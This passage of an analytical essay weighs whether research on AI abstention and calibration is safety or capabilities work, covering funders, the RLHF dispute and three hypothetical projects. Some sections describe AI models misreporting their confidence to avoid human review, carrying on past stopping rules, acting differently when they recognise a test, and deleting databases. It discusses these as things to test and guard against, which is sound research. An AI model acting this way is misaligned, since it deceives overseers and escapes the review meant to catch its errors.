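Strauss and colleagues include hallucinations among the neglected subjects, and 24 papers is a small number. But companies wrote a larger share of the papers on accuracy than of the papers on generative AI in general, as one would expect if the market rewards this work. Their share was well below average in medicine and finance, where errors can be most harmful.

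The counts are small, and a keyword search will miss papers that use other words. The sample also leaves out firms that specialise in medical or financial AI, which may do this research themselves. Companies may be keeping more of their findings private, so a lack of papers doesn't prove that they aren't doing the work. But outsiders can't use or check unpublished findings, so for them the effect is similar to the work not being done.

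Strauss and colleagues also found that companies concentrate on studying models before release. They roughly estimated that only 15 to 35 per cent of papers on testing and evaluation, from companies and universities together, dealt substantively with what happens after release. Outsiders can't easily fill this gap, because the companies hold the records of how people use their systems. Those records may not be enough to study abstention. To measure selective risk in a hospital, a researcher needs the model's confidence, which the developer may have, and the patient's eventual diagnosis, which the hospital has.

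The study has no separate category for abstention, so the rest of the answer has to be inferred from companies' incentives. Companies have good reasons to improve when their models say "I don't know" to factual questions, because this raises a public score, and to improve routing and early stopping, because these cut costs. They have much less reason to study what clinicians do after an AI defers to them. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians missed more treatments after a deferral than when they worked without AI, but a developer's error statistics would not include those mistakes.

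Companies may also have little incentive to study who bears the remaining errors. A customer who buys a system for its average error rate may never ask how it performs for patients without a chest tube, and Strauss and colleagues report that only academics now pay attention to research on bias. Companies also have weak incentives to make agents ask for help before rare, irreversible actions, because the pauses annoy every user, while the disaster they prevent may never occur or may harm someone else. And a developer gains little commercially from checking whether a model conceals its confidence to further its own goals, at least until this hurts a customer.

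Product teams need the profitable kinds of abstention anyway, so safety researchers can often leave those to them and focus on the kinds that product teams don't work on.

### From adoption to stronger models

The argument about revenue is that better abstention leads a customer to automate some work, the customer pays an AI developer, and the developer spends part of the money on computing power and research, which produces stronger models sooner. At each step, some of the money can go elsewhere.

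The insurer with 10,000 claims a month spends $0.50 per claim on running the model. If all of that goes to the developer, it earns $5,000 a month. The insurer saves $65,000 a month compared with having people settle every claim. If a better confidence score cuts the deferred claims from 3,000 to 2,000, the insurer saves another $10,000 a month. At the same price per claim, the developer earns nothing extra, because the model already ran on every claim.

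Abstention raises the developer's income mainly when a customer wouldn't buy the model without it. Later improvements to abstention mostly benefit the customer, unless the developer can raise its price. Early stopping and routing to smaller models may reduce what each customer pays, though lower prices can attract more customers. An insurer that runs a free open model on its own computers pays no developer, and insurers don't spend their savings on training frontier models.

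A rough estimate of a project's effect on investment is

extra investment = yearly revenue that depends on the method × share spent on stronger AI × years by which the project brings the method forward

If 1,000 such insurers depended on the method, the developer would earn $60 million a year from them. If the developer spent half of that on stronger AI, and the project made the method available six months sooner, the project would add $15 million to that spending. All of these figures are invented. How much sooner the method becomes available is the hardest factor to estimate and matters most, because it is close to zero for a method that companies were about to develop themselves.

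The formula leaves out investors, who pay for expected growth as well as current income. An impressive product can attract far more investment than it earns in revenue, and an earlier dispute about safety research centred on this possibility.

### The dispute over training on human feedback

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's responses, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and developers train the first model to produce responses the second rates highly. Some of the researchers who developed the method wanted to make AI safer. OpenAI then used RLHF to train ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022.

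Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF from 2017 to 2020, defended that work a few months later in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He argued that the simplest plausible ways of aligning AI involve people judging what it does, so researchers need a working version before they can study how it fails. He thought RLHF mattered little to revenue at the time, because training a model to imitate good responses worked nearly as well and cruder fixes could deal with many of the obvious problems. He did not defend all RLHF work, and warned against assuming that progress in RLHF is progress in alignment.

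A commenter on the essay found this baffling so soon after ChatGPT, which they thought differed little from GPT-3 except for RLHF. They guessed that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as about $10 billion of extra investment would have, by starting a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation, and they attributed most of that effect to RLHF.

The two sides disagree less about ChatGPT's effect than about what would have happened without RLHF. Someone could accept the $10 billion figure and still think that imitation would have achieved 90 per cent of that success, which leaves $1 billion for RLHF. If another team would soon have developed the method anyway, the safety researchers' share is smaller still. The writer of another comment under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* believed that the OpenAI team that built ChatGPT, under John Schulman, would have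 done RLHF or something equally good anyway.

The same commenter was more persuaded by the criticism that most of the research meant to follow RLHF had not worked well on models as weak as GPT-3. If so, safety researchers gained less than they had hoped from having the basic method early. Early work on a commercially valuable method, including abstention, is easier to defend if it lets researchers start on a harder problem right away.

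Like RLHF, abstention can make a model much more acceptable to users without giving it more knowledge, and companies want both for their own reasons. Both also work best on the easier part of a problem, because people can't give good feedback on work they are unable to judge, and a confidence threshold can't catch mistakes made with high confidence.

The differences between abstention and RLHF mostly make abstention less likely to attract a surge of investment. RLHF shaped every response and helped turn a text predictor into something the public could use. Abstention withholds some responses, which lowers accuracy scores and may make a model less popular. Customers can often add a selection rule to a model themselves, and the basic idea is not new, since banks were already buying cheque readers that used it in the 1990s.

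Some abstention research also repairs damage from the kind of training that made chatbots popular, though chatbots sold very well without this repair. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk for the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, Vempala explained that later training can destroy a model's calibration when it penalises "I don't know" as heavily as a mistake.

Agents may be a closer parallel. If unreliability is the last thing keeping companies from letting agents work unattended for days, a method that made agents stop at the right moments could do for them roughly what RLHF did for chatbots. Investors might respond long before the revenue arrived.

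### Safety that sells

In *ASI existential risk* (2025), the scientist and writer Michael Nielsen extends the argument to technical alignment in general. He argues that the fundamental danger of artificial superintelligence is the power it gives people, whether or not the system escapes control. Faster science could make it easier to find "recipes for ruin", such as engineered pathogens. Technical alignment makes powerful systems controllable, which is what companies and armed forces want. According to the essay's abstract, alignment therefore acts as market-supplied safety and speeds up the development of the capabilities that create the danger.

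Nielsen's description of safety that sells is about alignment in general, but it fits abstention too. An AI laboratory assistant that recognises when a procedure is likely to fail would help someone making a pathogen as much as a team developing a vaccine. If misuse of powerful AI is the main danger, abstention does nothing to prevent it and may hasten it. Someone who worries more about accidents has reason to value abstention more.

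Nielsen's argument is too broad because it counts against almost anything that makes AI more dependable, including ordinary debugging. It also includes no estimate of how much any particular project speeds up AI progress. And it depends on market demand for this kind of safety, but the stronger that demand is, the sooner companies will produce it without help. A safety researcher who refuses to work on factual abstention may therefore delay it by very little.

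The argument is more useful as a reason to prefer safety work that the market undersupplies. For example, a study of how clinicians behave after an AI model defers to them would earn the model's developer little and would not make the model stronger. But neglected research can later become profitable. Companies have little reason today to teach agents when to ask for help, yet if outside researchers solved that problem, companies could trust agents with much more work.

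## How a funder or researcher can classify a project

Funders have supported research on uncertainty for different reasons. DARPA (2019), the US military's research agency, launched its Competency-Aware Machine Learning programme because autonomous systems couldn't tell their human partners when a change in weather or lighting had reduced the systems' competence. It wanted to turn machines from tools into trusted partners. According to DARPA's *CAML*, a summary of the now-ended programme, machines that could assess their own competence would help operators decide how much autonomy to give them. The programme therefore aimed partly at wider use of autonomous systems.

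The US National Science Foundation (NSF) treated unjustified confidence as a safety problem in *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), a $20 million call for proposals in partnership with the philanthropic funders Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. The call gives "reporting unjustified confidence levels out-of-distribution" as an example of a silent failure, meaning that a system may claim to be sure about inputs unlike those it was built for, and nobody notices. NSF excluded projects that would improve safety mainly by improving standard performance, such as accuracy on ordinary tasks. A selector that leaves a model's answers unchanged would pass this rule. Training a model to abstain might not, because some of the benefit can come from better answers.

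NSF divided the first $10.9 million among 11 projects. A University of Wisconsin-Madison project was to detect data outside the normal range, and a Princeton project was to monitor robots and intervene when necessary. NSF alone chose the winners, so the awards are weak evidence of what its partners would have preferred.

Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) offered about $40 million for technical safety research in 21 areas, none of which has calibration or abstention in its title. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) did not explain the omission. It focused mainly on AI agents that develop goals nobody gave them and on techniques that would still work on superintelligent systems. The omission fits that focus, because a confidence threshold does little against a system that is rightly confident in a harmful plan. But Open Philanthropy also said its list was "biased toward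 areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with", so leaving out an area does not necessarily mean it considered that area unimportant.

Schmidt Sciences, another philanthropic funder, includes some uncertainty work. Its *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025) announced 27 projects on the safety properties of AI, which it called an "essential yet underfunded" subject. Its later research agenda, *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026), invites work on estimating the probability of serious failures too rare to appear in a finite test. That work mostly concerns uncertainty about the system, whereas abstention research usually concerns the system's own uncertainty about an answer. The agenda excludes near-term product engineering and capability tests with no clear link to safety.

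Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences supported the reliability study by Rabanser and colleagues, and OpenAI and Google supplied computing credits for it. Safety funders and AI developers can evidently want the same research, so a project's backers are a poor guide to its classification.

### The 2022 ratings

Work can count as safety research and still be a weak use of scarce safety money. In 2022, Hendrycks and Woodside gave a range of safety problems one to three dots each for importance (how much risk substantial progress would remove), neglectedness (how little attention the problem gets) and tractability (how much progress extra resources would bring).

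| | Importance | Neglectedness | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretable uncertainty | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Anomaly detection | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Honest AI | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Interpretable uncertainty, the closest of these to abstention, covers calibration and clearer ways for a model to express doubt. Hendrycks and Woodside compared it to calibrating the dials in a chemical plant, since workers who can't trust the dials may ignore a real warning. They gave it one dot for neglectedness because perhaps three times as many people were working on it as on anomaly detection. They also reported the criticism that it helps human operators but doesn't make the model itself less hazardous.

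Honest AI scores at least as high as anomaly detection in every column, and anomaly detection scores at least as high as interpretable uncertainty, so the order is the same however a funder weights the three factors. But the ratings are rough and four years old, and Hendrycks and Woodside expected honesty to become less neglected soon. They also made exceptions within each area. For example, they thought calibration against people trying to fool the model was highly neglected.

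### Three hypothetical projects

A rating for a whole field can't settle what to do with a single application. Consider three invented ones:

- An insurance project improves the confidence score that decides which claims a model may settle without a person.
- A stopping project builds a software agent that asks before taking an irreversible action, such as deleting a database, when conditions are unlike any it has met.
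- An honesty project tests whether models report their confidence truthfully when they gain by hiding doubt.

The honesty project needs a way to tell a lie from a mistake. Suppose a model gets 60 per cent of some questions right and reports 60 per cent confidence in its answers. The researchers then reward it for avoiding human review, and waive the review whenever it reports more than 90 per cent confidence. If it now reports 95 per cent and is still right 60 per cent of the time, it may be lying, or the new rewards may have made it overconfident. A probe of the model's internal activations could help to distinguish the two. If the probe still indicates about 60 per cent confidence, the model is probably lying.

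A funder can ask five questions about each project, in this order: which harm it reduces, whether it makes models more capable, whether it will lead to more work running unattended, who would otherwise pay for it, and whether the method still works with unfamiliar inputs and dishonest reports. The second, third and fourth questions each cover a different meaning of "capabilities", which can refer to a stronger model, a more useful product or faster investment.

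### Which harm the project reduces

The insurance project would let the insurer defer 2,000 claims a month to staff instead of 3,000, with the same 3 per cent error rate on the rest. If staff get 5 per cent of the deferred claims wrong, total errors fall from 360 to 340 a month. At $200 an error, that prevents $4,000 of harm a month, while the insurer saves $10,000 on reviews. Most of the benefit is therefore cheaper claims handling. The errors matter to the people affected, but an appeal can usually correct them.

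The stopping project deals with rarer and worse mistakes. Suppose an agent performs 10,000 tasks a month and wrongly deletes a database once in every 20,000 tasks, costing $1 million each time. Preventing half of these deletions would save $250,000 a month on average, although the overall error rate would hardly change. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety violations out of their overall reliability score for a similar reason, since an agent that behaves well 99 per cent of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1 per cent would look good on average.

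The honesty project does not directly prevent mistakes. Hendrycks and Mazeika think research should not have to be directly linked to a particular failure, because accidents in complex systems have many contributing causes. They count better monitoring tools and test requirements as ways of reducing risk. An honesty test could show that a model's confidence reports are worthless when they matter, which would cast doubt on every safeguard that uses them. The harm at stake may be the largest of the three, but it is the most speculative.

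In their questionnaire, Hendrycks and Mazeika ask researchers to describe a future scenario in which their research could prevent a sudden, large loss of life or, if that doesn't apply, one in which it could be highly beneficial. The insurance project would have to use the second kind of scenario. The stopping project could use the first if its agents ran a power grid, but probably not if they only organized files.

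### Whether general capability rises

Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend measuring how much a method improves the safety metric and whether anyone could use it to raise general capabilities. If only the safety metric rises, there is a clear case for calling the work safety research. If general capabilities rise too, the researchers have to show that safety improved more than it would have through ordinary progress in AI.

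The insurance project's safety metric should be one that greater accuracy alone can't improve, such as AUROC. The model gives the same answers as before, so its accuracy when it has to decide every claim stays at 90 per cent, and on a narrow reading the project passes.

But the second measurement concerns what people could do with the method, and the researchers might not have tried the most productive use. A score that recognises doubtful insurance claims would help little with mathematics, but people could use a general technique for scoring a language model's answers to choose among several attempts at a problem, so its developers should test that use too. The questionnaire also lists efficiency among the general goals that suggest a capabilities externality, so a score that made AI cheaper to run would count even if accuracy stayed the same.

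Suppose the stopping project trains its agent to stop in 80 per cent of the dangerous test cases, up from 40 per cent, while the share of ordinary tasks it completes falls from 85 to 82 per cent. The training has clearly improved safety and slightly reduced capability. If the share of ordinary tasks completed rose to 92 per cent instead, the training would also have made the agent more capable. The funder would then need to compare it with an equally capable agent that had no training in stopping.

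A loss of capability can be a problem too. Hendrycks and Mazeika warn that when a safety method strongly reduces a system's economic usefulness, competition may keep companies from adopting it unless regulators require it. This could happen to a method that made an agent stop ten times a day for no good reason.

The honesty project doesn't produce a better model, so its direct effect on capability should be close to zero. But Hendrycks and Woodside point out that lie detection could uncover knowledge a model has but doesn't use, and developers might then draw out more advanced abilities. The researchers could limit this side effect by publishing the test and its results without a training method based on the probe.

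### Whether more work will run unattended

The insurance project passes both measurements and still raises the automated share of claims from 70 to 80 per cent. Humans would otherwise decide the extra 1,000 claims a month, so the increase need not do harm, and total errors fall slightly. In a business where cheap decisions lead to many new ones, the funder would also have to estimate whether use will grow past the break-even point.

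The stopping project is harder to judge. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent needs to be more reliable the more autonomy it has. An unpredictable mistake is usually just annoying if a person reviews the agent's work before it takes effect, but it is a real failure if nobody does, so they consider reliability a precondition for unattended use. An agent that reliably stopped at the right moment would remove one of the main reasons for supervising it.

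The project's effect therefore depends on how the companies that would adopt its method use agents now. If they already let agents change live databases unattended, the project will mainly prevent accidents. If they still check every change, it may lead them to stop checking, and then any dangerous action the agent fails to recognise will go ahead. A funder can ask these companies which permissions they give their agents today and which they would add if the method worked.

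The honesty project's effect depends on its result. Evidence that models hide doubt would give companies a reason to keep human reviewers. Finding no hidden doubt might persuade companies to remove them, which would be dangerous if the models had seemed honest only because they recognised the test.

### Who would pay otherwise

Insurers have a strong financial reason to fund the insurance project themselves. If it costs $200,000, one insurer that saves $10,000 a month recovers the cost in 20 months, and ten such insurers sharing the cost recover it in two. A safety grant would therefore make the method available only slightly sooner.

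Some funders make this judgement explicitly. The Cooperative AI Foundation's call for research on large groups of interacting AI agents, *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, predicts that market forces will address some of the problems and offers funding for work on those that "fall through the gaps".

The stopping project falls partly into such a gap. A company gets bad publicity if its agent deletes a customer's data, so it will probably add a confirmation step for the best-known dangerous commands. It has less reason to pay for expensive tests of how its agent behaves in unusual conditions. A funder could leave the confirmation step to the company and pay for the tests.

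The honesty project has no obvious customer. Hendrycks and Mazeika expect problems to be neglected when they don't fit companies' short-term incentives or when they concern rare events with severe consequences, and hidden doubt fits both descriptions. Developers may run similar tests on their own models, but outside researchers would still be useful because a developer can choose the conditions in which its model looks best.

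### Unfamiliar inputs and dishonest reports

The insurer sets its threshold using past claims, but claims made after an unusual flood may look different. The researchers can test for this by holding back all the claims from one type of policy and checking whether the error rate on them stays near 3 per cent. The claims model has no incentive to misreport its confidence, but claimants may learn to exploit it. If fraudsters find wording that produces a high score, they can submit false claims that no person will read. A project on this problem would have a stronger case for safety funding than the original, because Hendrycks and Woodside considered this part of calibration research highly neglected.

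The stopping project is meant to handle unfamiliar conditions, so its tests have to include some that the designers didn't know about when they built the agent. A separate team could create these. If the agent stops only when its own confidence is low, an agent whose goal is to finish its task can report high confidence and carry on. A rule in the surrounding software that blocks deletions until a person approves them doesn't depend on the agent's reported confidence, but it covers only the commands that someone thought to list. Hendrycks and Woodside suggested that a detector could block any unprecedented action, which would cover more, but they also reported slow progress on detecting unusual images.

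The person who answers the agent's question can also fail. Hendrycks and Mazeika's questionnaire has a box for methods that depend strongly on human reliability, because they hold that any such system is unreliable. A researcher working on deferral has to tick that box. Hendrycks and Mazeika add that no single answer decides whether a project is worthwhile, but a funder who sees this box ticked should ask how busy and how well informed the reviewers will be.

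The honesty project studies dishonest reports, and its main weakness is that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Hendrycks and Woodside recorded the criticism that honesty research used contrived situations and goaded models into lying. They also mention a subtler danger, that developers who select strongly for honest models might end up with some that are unaware of their own harmful tendencies. Such a model would pass the test while giving a false picture of itself. In its 2026 call for proposals, Schmidt Sciences warned applicants that a new benchmark needs a credible argument for its validity. For the honesty project, that means evidence that the test predicts what models do in real use.

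### Which projects deserve safety money

Given these answers, a safety funder should leave the insurance project to insurers. It prevents some harm and does no obvious harm, but the people who would profit from it can pay for it. The honesty project has the strongest claim to safety funding, if its researchers can make the test realistic. The stopping project is dual-use, and whether to fund it depends mostly on whether its agents already work unattended.

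Someone who thinks AI systems are unlikely to deceive people would rank the stopping project first, because accidents by well-meaning agents are already happening. Someone who mainly fears misuse might fund neither project. The assessment shows that these people disagree about which harms are likely, not about whether abstention is safety research, but it doesn't settle their disagreement.

### Reliability as a third category

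A funder or researcher could also call this work reliability research instead of choosing between safety and capabilities. Rabanser and colleagues come close to this by describing reliability as an independent axis of progress. They measure it separately from accuracy, and use "safety" narrowly for how often an agent breaks its constraints and how much harm that does. They also point out that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals its user doesn't share.

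The third category makes reporting more honest. A developer whose new model has better confidence scores could announce progress in reliability without implying that the model is safe in every other way. Customers who only want to know whether a product works would get the information they need. The category also suits the insurance project much better than either of the old labels.

The reliability category is useful for describing results, but it works less well for deciding what to fund. The insurance and stopping projects would both count as reliability research, although one saves an insurer some labour and the other might prevent a disaster. The honesty project would be hard to place because it measures calibration to find deception. A funder with a reliability budget would still have to ask the same five questions about every application, and a funder without one might use the new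 label as an excuse to drop the stopping project.

### Paying for standards

There is still a case for spending safety money on methods that companies want. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that early research makes safety features cheaper and more mature, so later designers are more likely to include them. They cite an estimate from a 1984 report for the US Department of Defense that about 75 per cent of safety-critical decisions come early in a system's development. They also expect governments in a crisis to use whatever ideas are already available. If anomaly detection is simple and dependable by then, regulators could require it, and the same could be true of abstention.

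Rabanser and colleagues hope that reliability measures will give regulators concrete criteria they can audit. Companies have little reason to develop such criteria themselves. An insurer, for example, benefits from a better threshold but not from a public test that its competitors can use and that might show its own system to be unfit.

This argument favors funding tests and measurements over products. The insurance project could qualify if the researchers designed a public test of how claims systems perform on new kinds of policy and for different groups of customers, rather than improving one insurer's score. A regulator could then require every insurer to pass the test.

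A standard can also do harm. Rabanser and colleagues warn that developers may improve their scores without fixing the underlying failures. If regulators treat a pass as permission to remove human reviewers, the standard may increase the amount of work AI does without human review faster than it improves safety. The standard should therefore be one of several requirements, including monitoring after release.

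### Conditions for a grant

A funder can reduce many of the risks through the terms of the grant:

- The researchers publish error and coverage together, across the full range of thresholds. For the insurance project, they might report 3 per cent errors at 80 per cent coverage, 10 per cent when the model decides every claim, and 8 per cent on a type of policy it had never seen.
- They report both of the measurements that Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend, and if their method produces a confidence score, they also test whether it raises accuracy by choosing among several answers.
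- They state in advance the conditions in which the method should work, then test it in others. NSF required every proposal to describe these assumptions and a plan for validating the safety claims. It returned larger proposals without review if the plan didn't include experiments on an actual system.
- They study the people who receive the deferred cases. If that is too expensive, they show how the results change when reviewers are right 60, 80 or 95 per cent of the time, instead of assuming a single favourable figure.
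- Any company that tries out the method discloses how many cases its system handled unattended before and after, and how many of those it got wrong. Funders would then begin to collect the evidence on wider use that nobody has published.
- The researchers publish failures as well as successes. Schmidt Sciences expects applicants to explain what they would learn if the project failed, and a stopping rule that breaks down in unfamiliar conditions is something every company running such agents needs to know about.
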